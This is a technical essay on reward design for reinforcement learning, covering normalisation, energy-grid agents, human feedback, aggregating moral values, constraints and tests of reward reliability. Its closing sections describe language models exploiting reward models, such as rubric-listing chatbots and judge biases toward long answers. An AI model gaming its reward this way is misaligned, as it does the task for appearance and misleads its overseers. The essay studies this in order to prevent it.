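Binary rewards largely avoid the distortion caused by dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that in groups of eight with mixed results, this division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional scores have no such general limit. In the paper's study of recommendations, an item's score is the share of people who named it, and an item named by one person in 40 can receive the same advantage as one named by all 40.

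The damage from dividing by the spread of scores varies in practice. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events and found that the division made its probabilities too extreme but did not much change how often it picked the right outcome. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), the division made almost no difference in most tests. Where the measured spread was similar across groups, dividing by it could not distort much.

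A designer can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between these methods. But leaving out the division also has risks when training combines several rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model learning to use software tools got the required format right 76% of the time with the division and never without it.

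Setting a floor on the divisor is more cautious. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula that divides by the standard deviation or a small constant, whichever is larger. The constant is meant to prevent division by almost zero, but a designer could set it to the judge's margin of error. With a floor of 0.05, the answers scored 0.50 and 0.51 would get advantages of −0.1 and +0.1.

### How Q-SOM decides whether to keep a change

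A household can try only one action each hour, so Q-SOM can't compare several actions in the same situation, as one can with eight answers from a language model to the same question. It instead compares a new action with the value it has recorded for the old one. As in the example of the 10% rule, it moves towards a noisy action only if $r + \gamma \max Q(s',a')$ exceeds the old $Q(s,a)$. Because the test includes the value of the next situation, Q-SOM can reject an action that makes everyone comfortable now but leaves the battery empty for the evening.

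Only the direction of the difference matters for this test. If the noisy action passes, the typical action moves a fixed share of the way towards it, which is one fifth in the best configuration in *Learning behaviours*. A household that usually consumes 1,200 watt-hours and tries 1,120 would move to 1,184, whether the improvement was tiny or huge. A graded reward helps here mainly by letting small improvements pass. (The size of the improvement does affect the recorded action values, and through them how often the program chooses that action later.)

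The test can count good luck as improvement. Suppose the typical action earns 0.5 an hour, so its long-run value is 5. In one hour, the neighbours happen to use less energy, which raises the household's reward by 0.05 whatever action the household takes. A noisy action that is 0.02 worse than the typical one now earns 0.53. The test compares $0.53 + 4.5 = 5.03$ with 5, so the program moves towards the worse action.

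Errors like this partly cancel out over many hours, and difference rewards reduce them by removing much of the neighbours' influence. A change of season is harder to handle because it causes errors in the same direction for many hours. In spring, almost any change could pass the test until the recorded values catch up, and in autumn even good changes could fail.

### When people grade progress

People also tend to judge a learner against its own past, even when nobody asks them to. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. These were the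 average ratings of its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Earlier behaviour | Rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step if they had seen worse behaviour before it, and criticised it if they had seen behaviour that was as good or better. This is decent evidence that feedback depends on what the learner currently does, but people weren't scoring only the change. If they had been, the "alright" dogs, which hadn't changed, would have scored about 0, and the "good" dogs, which had got worse, would have scored lowest.

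MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the situation if the learner keeps acting as it does now. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 2, 5 and 8. The middle action gets +3 while the learner always chooses the worst action, but −3 once it always chooses the best. An action that the learner always chooses gets 0, much as trainers gradually stop praising behaviour that a learner has mastered.

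Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses this feedback directly to make actions more or less likely. The feedback also removes the incentive to walk in circles. Once a dog always walks the loop, each step is no better than usual, so the praise should fall to 0. Real trainers only partly reduce their praise. In Ho and colleagues' earlier experiment, praise for correct steps declined over the days but stayed positive after the dog had learned the task.

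In a test on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, so ordinary users might not do as well. An older method, TAMER, learned only three of the five. In one failure, the trainer had rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, and later rewarded it just once. Because TAMER treats feedback as an estimate of how good an action is in itself, the weaker reward lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove off.

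*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where the program learns from raw pixels. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH can settle on a worse policy than necessary because it doesn't discount later feedback properly. They proved that a modified version converges whether trainers give ordinary rewards, say whether each action was right, or grade improvement. The proof assumes that trainers are consistent, but people often aren't.

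A designer who collects human ratings therefore needs to find out whether people are grading the action or the progress. Suppose a household learns to share energy fairly and keeps doing so. If raters grade its progress and the designer treats their grades as absolute scores, the household's reward will fall towards 0 even though its behaviour has not got worse. The problem would be smaller if raters didn't know which household took an action or what it had done before.

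### Making decline cost more than improvement earns

A designer might penalise a fall from 0.7 to 0.4 more than they reward a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, reasoning that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. If losses count double, the cycle from 0.4 to 0.7 and back gives $0.3 - 0.54 = -0.24$. This stops a household from gaining reward by repairing its own damage, but the plain difference already does that.

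The extra penalty also discourages exploration. Suppose a random change is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.1. Its average reward is 0 under the plain difference, but −0.05 if losses count double. A learner that controls how much it varies its actions will learn to vary them less, before it finds out which actions work. Q-SOM adds a fixed amount of noise, so it can't stop exploring, but it will still favour actions that keep the score steady.

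Penalising a fall in score more than rewarding an equal rise can lead a learner to prefer a steady low score to a higher one that varies. For example, a household's score might alternate between 0.8 and 0.6 because of the weather if it shared its energy, and stay at 0.4 if it didn't. If the reward is the change in score and losses count double, sharing earns a discounted total of about −0.64 from a starting score of 0.4, while not sharing earns 0, so the learner would choose not to share.

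Heavy penalties can also stop a learner from accepting a temporary loss for a larger gain. A household might let its score fall from 0.6 to 0.5 while it charges its battery, then reach 0.9 and stay there. Under the plain difference, this plan earns $-0.1 + 0.36 = 0.26$. If losses count five times as much as gains, it earns $-0.5 + 0.36 = -0.14$, and the learner stays at 0.6.

Changing the score itself is a better way to express concern about harm. If the score is the square root of comfort, a fall in comfort from 0.7 to 0.4 lowers the score by 0.20 and a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.32, so harm to people who are already cold counts for more. A full recovery cancels the penalty for the fall, apart from discounting, so the learner has no reason to avoid every temporary dip. For damage that warmth alone doesn't undo, such as a burst pipe, the score should stay low until someone has repaired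 it.

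## Combining several moral values into one reward

Most learning algorithms accept only one reward per action, so a designer who scores several moral values separately needs a formula, called an aggregation function, to combine the scores into one number. Any such formula gives the same reward to some actions that differ a lot ethically, and the designer has to choose which differences to leave out of the reward.

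### Sums, products and minimums

Chaput tries a weighted sum and a product in *Learning behaviours*. Both combine a building's over-consumption score $o$ with its comfort $c$:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = 0.8\,o + 0.2\,c \qquad R_{\text{product}} = o \times c$$

For AJAR, where each moral value has its own judge, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* uses the average or the minimum of the judges' scores. These formulas treat the same pairs of scores very differently:

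| Scores for two values | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The average gives the same reward, 0.5, to an action that is moderately good for both values and to one that fully satisfies the first and ignores the second. Chaput calls this a collision. Changing the weights changes which actions collide but does not prevent collisions. For example, if over-consumption has a weight of 0.8 and comfort 0.2, a rise of 0.4 in a household's comfort score offsets a fall of 0.1 in its over-consumption score.

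Weights can also mislead a designer who doesn't know how much each score varies. If the over-consumption score has a weight of 0.8 but only varies between 0.85 and 0.95, it can change the sum by at most 0.08. The comfort score, with a weight of 0.2, can change the sum by up to 0.2 if it ranges from 0 to 1.

Multiplying the scores makes it harder for a high score to compensate for a low one, which is why OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies helpfulness by safety. But different pairs of scores can still produce the same reward. For example, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.09, as do 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplication also requires scores that are never negative. The corrected over-consumption reward is −0.20 for a building that takes 300 watt-hours too much. Multiplying this by a comfort score of 0.9 gives −0.18, while multiplying it by 0.3 gives −0.06, so the building would get a higher reward for being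 colder.

Using the lowest score as the reward makes the program work on whichever value it currently serves worst. Chaput noticed that the program can get stuck. If a badly designed set of arguments caps one value's score at 0.2, the reward stays at 0.2 even if another value's score improves from 0.3 to 0.9, so the program isn't rewarded for the improvement.

Chaput's remedy is to pick one judge's score at random and use it as the reward, with better odds for lower scores. The probability of picking judge $j$, whose score is $f_j$, is

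$$P(j) = \frac{1-f_j}{\sum_k (1-f_k)}$$

For scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the rule picks them with probabilities 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The program therefore receives some feedback on every value, but the average reward can fall when a score improves. If one score stays at 0.1 and the other rises from 0.5 to 1, the average reward falls from 0.24 to 0.10, because the rule never picks a perfect score when another score is lower.

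The randomness also interferes with Q-SOM's test for improvements. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the average reward is 0.28, but in a quarter of the hours the program receives 0.8 or 0.9. Q-SOM would probably count whatever change it tried in those hours as an improvement.

Mixing the minimum with a little of the average avoids both problems. With 90% minimum and 10% average, scores of 0.2 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.215, while 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.23. The lowest score still has the most weight, but improving the other score always raises the reward.

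AJAR's experiments don't show which function best handles conflict between values, because the values can't have conflicted much under those judges' rules. Programs scored above 0.9 even when the reward was the minimum across values, which is possible only if every value averages above 0.9.

### Why 0.91 isn't better than 0.85

In the small neighbourhood without seasons, Q-SOM scored 0.91 with the weighted sum and 0.85 with the product. Chaput scored each set of programs with the reward that trained it, as with AJAR's judgment functions, so the gap doesn't show that the sum produced better behaviour. For example, a neighbourhood with steady scores of 0.90 on over-consumption and 0.94 on comfort would earn 0.91 under the sum and 0.85 under the product.

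An average product of 0.85 gives stronger assurance than a sum of 0.91 that both scores are high. When both scores lie between 0 and 1, their product can't exceed either of them, so an average product of 0.85 means that both values averaged at least 0.85. A sum of 0.91 is possible with a comfort score of only 0.55, as long as nobody over-consumes.

### Compromises that no weights can select

A weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise altogether, as Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) explain in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a survey of learning with several goals. Suppose a household has three options, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on comfort and inclusiveness. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme options earns at least 0.5 and the compromise earns 0.4. Maximising either the minimum or the product of the two scores would select the compromise.

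With a minimum or a product, the result also depends on whether the designer combines the scores at every step or adds them up over time first. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery truck that serves two clients and must keep both. The truck can deliver to only one client per step, so the minimum at each step is always 0. If the designer takes the minimum of the two clients' total deliveries, the best policy alternates between them, and the program has to keep track of whom it has served.

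Totals make sense for parcels but would be a poor way to score warmth. A home that alternates hourly between comfortable and freezing has a decent total, even though the people in it are cold half the time. Averaging over many days can hide even more. A truck that picks one of two clients at random each morning and serves only that client all day treats both equally on average, but leaves one of them with nothing each day.

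### Strict priority through very large weights

Some designers rank moral values instead of trading them off against each other, because they think one should always come first. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 test scenarios built around such rankings. The scenarios are small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. A robot has to reach a goal, and on the way it can pull levers or push bystanders. In one scenario, five people die if it does nothing, three die if it pulls the lever, and one dies if it pushes that person in front of the trolley.

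Norms about actions and events, such as not pushing anyone, carry a one-off penalty, which the robot incurs in full the first time it breaks the norm in a run and not again for later violations. Norms about the amount of harm carry proportional penalties, so harming three of a possible five people incurs three fifths of the norm's weight. Only the proportional penalties are graded. Once the robot has pushed one person, the norm against pushing gives it no reason to avoid pushing another in the same run.

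The weights enforce the ranking. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has the weight

$$w_{\text{higher}} = \frac{(\text{sum of all lower weights}) + 1}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest difference worth counting, such as 0.01. With two norms, the higher one has a weight of $(1+1)/0.01 = 200$. An improvement of 0.01 on that norm is worth 2, which is more than the lower norm can ever contribute. Dividing the weighted total by 201 gives a score between 0 and 1:

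| Choice | Deaths | Score if not pushing comes first | Score if fewer deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both columns rank the choices as intended, but the lower-ranked norm gets only 1/201 of the scale, or about 0.5%. When not pushing is the higher-ranked norm, saving two people by pulling the lever raises the score by 0.002, and a program that lets all five people die still scores 0.995.

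Such a small difference barely guides learning. Suppose the robot is still exploring and accidentally pushes someone in 1% of its attempts. Those accidents make the score vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the lever is better than doing nothing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the robot would need about 39,000 attempts at each. The problem is worse with longer rankings. With six norms and the same $\beta$, the lowest norm gets about one part in 21 billion, which is too small to change a score near 1 stored as a 32-bit number, a format common in neural networks.

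Rosen and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the moral costs in its reward. In a scenario where the robot could push someone, pull a lever or sacrifice itself, PPO scored 0.996 with the costs and 0.192 without them. A robot that acted at random scored 0.955. Most of the gap therefore arose because training on the plain reward, which penalised harm to the robot but not to people, produced much worse behaviour than chance.

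Better evidence comes from the scenario with five, three or one deaths, where PPO scored 0.931 with the moral costs and 0.413 without them, while a random robot scored 0.467. But these scores mostly measure obedience to the top norms. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a dilemma between equally important norms.

A learner can avoid the huge weights by keeping separate action values and comparing them in order of priority, as Neufeld's does with penalties and game points. Differences on the lower value then keep their full size. But continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so an action that is 0.001 better on the top value would be chosen even if it scored 0 on everything else. The designer therefore has to decide how close two actions' scores must be to count as tied.

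### Obligations and good deeds

Large weights may be unnecessary if the designer knows what the program could gain by misbehaving. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, look for the smallest weight that makes ethical behaviour the best choice. They first split the ethical reward in two, because some acts are obligatory and others are praiseworthy but optional:

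$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w\,(R_{\text{norms}} + R_{\text{praise}})$$

Each norm violation subtracts 1 from $R_{\text{norms}}$. Praiseworthy acts add to $R_{\text{praise}}$ according to how good they are, up to 1 per act. Acts that are slightly bad but permitted score 0.

In their example, a robot on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another robot, or take it to a bin. Hitting the other robot scores −1, using the bin scores 1, and throwing the rubbish aside harmlessly scores 0. For the task of getting to work, the robot loses 1 point per step and earns 20 when it arrives.

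Suppose the trip takes three steps longer if the robot uses the bin than if it throws the rubbish aside. It gives up 3 points for one ethical point, so $w$ has to be more than 3. If hitting the other robot would save one more step, the bin costs 4 points compared with that but gains 2 ethical points, and a weight above 2 is enough to prevent it. The weight has to cover the most tempting alternative:

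$$w > \max_{\pi}\; \frac{V_{\text{task}}(\pi) - V_{\text{task}}(\pi^*)}{V_{\text{ethics}}(\pi^*) - V_{\text{ethics}}(\pi)}$$

Here $V$ is a policy's total reward of each kind, $\pi^*$ is the ethical policy that does best at the task, and $\pi$ is any policy that isn't fully ethical. In this example a weight of 3.1 would be enough, so the number of steps still visibly affects the reward.

With a large enough weight, every policy that maximises the combined reward is ethical and, among the ethical policies, best at the task. This guarantee requires that the norms do not contradict each other and that at least one policy breaks no norms while collecting as much praise as any policy could. It covers only policies that maximise the combined reward, so a program that is still learning may misbehave.

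The second condition can easily fail. Suppose a household can do two extra good deeds, each worth 1, but only by breaking one norm. Breaking it earns $2 - 1 = 1$, so the learner breaks it, and a larger $w$ only strengthens the incentive. Separate weights for norms and praise would solve this problem, but they wouldn't help in a shortage where a household can't both stay within its allowance and keep its children warm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set such dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine's mistake does no more harm than a person's when there are good arguments for every option. This argument is less reassuring when the same program makes the same choice in thousands of homes.

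The definition of ethical behaviour is also very demanding. Philosophers call good deeds supererogatory when they go beyond duty and people may leave them undone. But a policy counts as ethical here only if it collects all the praise available, so the program must do every such deed it can, however much that hinders its task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that this can seem too restrictive but say that the guarantee requires it. Deschamps and colleagues describe a later version of the method that handles several moral values.

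### Voting between moral theories

A weighted sum makes sense only if the scores share a unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) considers a designer who isn't sure which moral theory is correct. The designer could multiply each theory's scores by its credence, the probability that it is the right one, and add the results. But a theory that counted harm in millionths of a unit would then have a million times as much influence as it would if it used whole units. Ecoffet and Lehman want a theory's influence to depend only on its credence, so they replace the sum with a vote among the theories.

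In the first method, each theory gets the same number of votes and is trained to use them to its own advantage. The program multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. The weakness is that when there is only one decision to make, each theory puts all its votes on its favourite action. A theory with 51% credence then always gets its way, whether two lives or two hundred are at stake, and compromises never win. When the program faced two dilemmas in a row without knowing how serious the second would be, the theories saved some votes, and the stakes began to affect the result.

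Their second method derives the votes from the theories' own action values:

$$\text{vote for } a = \sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

$C_i$ is theory $i$'s credence, $\mu_i(s)$ is its average value for the actions available in situation $s$, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of its values across all situations. Take a trolley problem with three choices and suppose, for simplicity, that this is the only situation. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the program causes, and treats pushing someone as especially bad. Each has 50% credence:

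| Choice | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man | −1 | −4 | +0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Pull the lever | −2 | −1 | +0.39 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | +0.98 | −0.20 |

The compromise wins the vote. If the utilitarian scores were a thousand times as large, pushing the man would have the highest summed score, but the votes would stay the same.

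Dividing by the spread means that adding an option both theories reject can change the decision, as Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate with a "doomsday" button. Suppose the trolley is heading for either two or ten people, equally often, and pulling the lever would kill one person instead. When there are ten, the utilitarian theory favours the lever by 2.8 and the deontological theory opposes it by 2.0, so the program pulls it. The button scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one, so adding it increases the utilitarian spread much more. The utilitarian theory then favours the lever by only 0.06 while the deontological theory opposes it by 0.22, so the program doesn't pull it and ten people die.

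Removing an option that every theory rejects works here, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend this to harder cases. No voting rule can avoid every such problem. Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and never changes its choice because of an irrelevant option must let one voter decide everything. The method with vote budgets was unaffected by the doomsday button, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that it can sometimes choose an action that every theory considers worse than another.

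Voting suits theories that share no unit, but it is less suitable for the energy grid's values if their scores already have comparable meanings. Dividing by the spread can exaggerate tiny differences, as it does in GRPO, so a gap of 0.01 on affordability could count as much as a gap of 1 on inclusiveness. Ecoffet and Lehman mention the alternative of assuming that a common scale exists and inferring it from experts' judgements.

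### Keeping the scores separate

Every method so far settles conflicts between values before the program encounters them. Chaput's thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* instead keeps a separate action value for each moral value. If three actions score 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, and 0 and 1 on two moral values, all three average 0.5, and a program that uses only the average might as well choose at random. Keeping the scores separate allows the program to detect the trade-off and leave the choice to a person.

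The program first has to find good actions for people with different priorities. Chaput trains five versions, one that weights the four values equally and four that each put 90% of the weight on a single value. Each version tries its actions about equally often, so that none looks good or bad by luck because it was rarely tried. Chaput acknowledges that this may miss good actions for priorities that fall between these five. A dissertation by Ropke (2026) develops the general idea of splitting a problem with several goals into single-goal problems.

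The program then discards every dominated action. One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The remaining actions form the Pareto front. Chaput first defined a dilemma as any situation with more than one action on the front, but every situation met that definition. For example, an action that scores 0.900001 on one value and 0 on the other three stays on the front beside one that scores 0.9 on all four.

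Chaput therefore lets each user set a threshold for each value, such as 80% for the first and 75% for the second. Each percentage is measured against the value the action would have had if every reward had been perfect, because a raw action value of 6 is good if the maximum is 7 but mediocre if the maximum is 11. When at least one action on the front meets every threshold, the program takes the one with the highest total. When none does, the situation is a dilemma and the program asks the user. These thresholds avoid the problem with a binary reward because the program applies them only after it has learned from the graded scores.

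The user chooses an action and marks the range of situations, such as certain hours and battery levels, in which the program should repeat that choice. To keep the choice manageable, the program drops nearly identical actions, which cut the number of options from 8–25 to 2–6.

In a test of 10,000 steps, the program prompted the user for help 42 times, mostly near the beginning. Chaput was the only user and had set the thresholds so high that every step counted as a dilemma. Lower thresholds would have led to fewer prompts, but the number also depends on how broadly the user marks situations. One of Chaput's first answers settled about 800 later dilemmas, and someone who wanted to consider those cases more carefully would have had to answer more often. An earlier attempt to group situations automatically produced 1,826 groups, far too many to ask a user about.

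If the thresholds are too low, the program settles conflicts by the highest total without telling anyone, and the collisions caused by averaging come back. The program also stops learning once it is in use, so it can't adapt if the neighbourhood changes. Another problem is that the user may have an interest in the outcome. For example, setting the threshold for inclusiveness to 0% stops the program from ever asking about a neighbour who is cold. Chaput asks whether users should be able to make a program ignore a moral value in this way. At least for values that protect other people, someone other than the user should set the minimum.

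### Hard limits beside grades

A minimum that no user can lower is a hard limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps such limits out of the reward. The program maximises its expected return $J_R$ while the expected cost $J_{C_i}$ of each kind of violation stays within a limit $d_i$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

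With a limit, the full graded reward still determines which of the policies that respect it is best. A weight of 200 would instead compress the other values into a small part of the scale.

Rosen and colleagues tested two algorithms designed to train a program to keep within a limit. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty that grows while the program exceeds the limit and shrinks while it stays within it. In the scenario with five, three or one deaths, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.347, worse than acting at random. CPO scored 0.704, compared with 0.931 for PPO with the moral costs in its reward. A designer therefore can't assume that a program will stay within a limit just because its training included one.

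The designer also has to decide what the limit applies to. A limit on expected cost allows occasional violations, so a limit of 0.01 power cuts a day permits one every 100 days on average. If several norms share a single limit, as in MoralityGym's combined cost, a program can violate one norm more by violating another less. Separate limits prevent that. When even one violation is too many, the program needs a filter like Neufeld's. Deschamps and colleagues point to shielding, which uses formal logic to enforce rules on a program's behaviour, but at the time of their survey they considered extending it to several goals future work.

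Finally, the program needs a rule for when no action satisfies the limits. Chaput uses two simulated users to show how much this rule matters. The "flexible ecologist" considers only actions that keep comfort above a threshold and picks the most sustainable of them. The "activist ecologist" considers only actions that are sustainable enough and picks the most comfortable. If no action meets the threshold, the first user maximises comfort, which in a winter shortage would keep the home as warm as possible, and the second maximises sustainability, which would leave the home cold.

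## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

A designer needs to know whether a higher reward means better behaviour. They can't compare the system's actions with the best ones, because nobody knows what those are. But for many pairs of actions, people agree which is better, and a good reward should score that action higher.

### Ten pairs of actions

The designer asks people to compare pairs of actions and keeps the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. The designer then computes the reward for both actions in each pair and counts how often it ranks them correctly, ties them or reverses them. The set should include some pairs that people find equally good, because a reward can also be wrong by scoring one of those actions higher than the other.

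The pairs below test two rewards for the 10% rule, assuming average consumption of 1,000 watt-hours. The binary reward is 1 for consumption up to 1,100 watt-hours and 0 above that. The graded reward is 1.1 minus the household's consumption divided by the average. The household is warm in both cases of each pair unless the table shows otherwise.

| Better action | Worse action | Binary reward | Graded reward |
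|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 Wh | 1,300 Wh | 0, 0: tied | −0.10, −0.20: correct |
| 1,120 Wh | 1,200 Wh | 0, 0: tied | −0.02, −0.10: correct |
| 1,100 Wh | 1,200 Wh | 1, 0: correct | 0, −0.10: correct |
| 1,050 Wh | 1,300 Wh | 1, 0: correct | 0.05, −0.20: correct |
| 1,000 Wh | 1,090 Wh | 1, 1: tied | 0.10, 0.01: correct |
| 800 Wh, warm rooms | 0 Wh, freezing rooms | 1, 1: tied | 0.30, 1.10: reversed |
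| 1,200 Wh, keeps a sick child warm | 1,000 Wh, leaves the child cold | 0, 1: reversed | −0.10, 0.10: reversed |
| 1,000 Wh, gives spare energy away | 1,000 Wh, wastes spare energy | 1, 1: tied | 0.10, 0.10: tied |
| **Equally good** | **Equally good** | | |
| 1,000 Wh | 1,003 Wh | 1, 1: tied | 0.100, 0.097: separated |
| 900 Wh, all that one person needs | 1,050 Wh, all that a family needs | 1, 1: tied | 0.20, 0.05: separated |

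Of the eight pairs with a better action, the binary reward ranks two correctly, ties five and reverses one. The graded reward ranks five correctly, ties one and reverses two. Reversals matter more than ties, because a tie gives the learner no direction and a reversal trains it to behave worse.

Both of the graded reward's reversals occur because the formula leaves out what the household needs. Subtracting twice the unmet need, as a share of the average, corrects them. The freezing household's score falls from 1.10 to −0.50, and the score for leaving the child cold falls from 0.10 to −0.30. The designer should test the new formula on new pairs, because they wrote the repair to fit the existing ones. The test also needs many more pairs. Five correct out of eight is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 86%, while 200 pairs would give the rate to within about seven points.

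*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names the two quantities this test measures. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs of unequal quality that the reward ranks correctly, and specificity is the share of equally good pairs that it scores as ties. The binary reward has 25% discriminative ability and 100% specificity, while the graded reward has 62.5% and 0%. Treating any gap below 0.01 as a tie raises the graded reward's specificity to 50% without changing its discriminative ability.

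Leading reward models can give equally correct answers very different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 and had reward models score eight names, six of them singles or doubles champions. When gaps of up to 3 points counted as ties, one model ranked champions above non-champions in 83.3% of pairs but tied only 25% of the pairs of champions. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3, although both are correct answers.

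### Saturation, noise and cheap tricks

The pairs test uses actions that the designer chose, so the designer should also score the actions the learner actually takes. If most of them share the highest or lowest reward, the reward has saturated. Suppose training compares eight answers to each question and each answer passes with probability $p$. The chance that all eight get the same binary reward is

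$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The chance that eight independent answers all receive the same binary reward is under 1% when half the answers pass, but 66% when either 5% or 95% pass. A binary reward can therefore work well in the middle of training but give little guidance at the start and the end.

To measure noise, the designer scores the same action several times. If a language-model judge's scores for one action have a standard deviation of 0.03, the judge will wrongly rank two actions whose true scores differ by 0.05 about 12% of the time. Averaging four scores for each action lowers this to about 1%.

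But repetition can't reveal a consistent error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Scoring the same answer repeatedly will not reveal a consistent bias, such as a judge always favouring long answers. To find such biases, the designer has to look for simple strategies that score well. For example, a household could consume nothing or buy everything from the national grid, and a chatbot could list every consideration in the rubric without applying any of them. If such a strategy scores higher than a sincere attempt, the designer should fix the reward before training.

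The designer can also estimate which tricks will spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this by measuring, before reinforcement learning, how common a behaviour is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In the simplest such equation, each round of training multiplies the behaviour's odds by a constant factor. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and whose odds grow by 5% a round would reach 50% of answers after about 94 rounds. With twice the reward advantage, it would take about 47.

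The report fitted the speed of learning on a single run and then predicted the gains in 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The same method predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. But it can't predict a trick the model has not yet tried.

### Experiments with both kinds of reward

Chaput's energy-grid experiments don't compare a binary reward with a graded one. Several recent studies of language models do, and neither kind wins consistently.

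*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions using either a binary or a graded reward. The binary reward required an exact match with a reference answer. The graded reward was F1, which here gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "Simona Halep", the answer "Halep" gets 0 for exact match and an F1 of 0.67. Across five sets of questions, the model's average exact-match score was nearly the same after graded training (48.2) as after binary training (48.0).

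*R3S* (2026) compared binary and graded rewards for translating mathematics problems, both based on whether a model could solve the translated version. The binary reward required at least one correct solution. The graded reward was 1 if the success rate was close to the rate for the English original, 0.5 if it was lower and 0 if every attempt failed. The binary reward did slightly better, with 47.4% accuracy on a multilingual test compared with 46.8% for the graded one.

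*R3S* attributes the result to the limited number of attempts available for checking each translation. Suppose a translation is perfect, the model solves the problem half the time in either language, and the designer can run only four attempts. All four fail 6% of the time, so either reward will sometimes be 0 by bad luck. But exactly one succeeds 25% of the time, and the graded reward then wrongly gives the perfect translation only 0.5, so the extra level adds noise.

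Fine-grained scores can also be easier to exploit. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a chatbot for empathetic conversation, using as the reward the estimated probability that its reply was better than a reference reply. Converting one reward model's probabilities into a few discrete values gave better results than using them directly, and reward hacking began later.

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest an explanation in which true quality comes in equal steps and the reward model adds an error of less than half a step. Every better answer then still scores higher than every worse one, so the model looks perfect on a test that only compares answers of unequal quality. But equally good answers almost always get different scores, and the learner can pick up whatever causes the difference, such as a style the reward model favours.

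Treating small gaps as ties helps only partly. With the best tolerance, two thirds of a step, the reward ranks 78% of neighbouring pairs correctly and ties 89% of equal pairs. Rounding the scores to the correct steps raises both figures to 100%. To find the steps in practice, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model several times with random parts switched off, and group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart given the variation between runs. On three tests of mathematics and instruction following, training with the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training with the original ones and often much better.

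The proof assumes that quality comes in a limited number of steps, on the grounds that people can perceive only so many differences. That is reasonable for questions about tennis, but less so for energy. Nobody would notice a household saving five watt-hours, yet thousands of such savings add up. A designer could round a judge's ratings but leave meter readings as they are.

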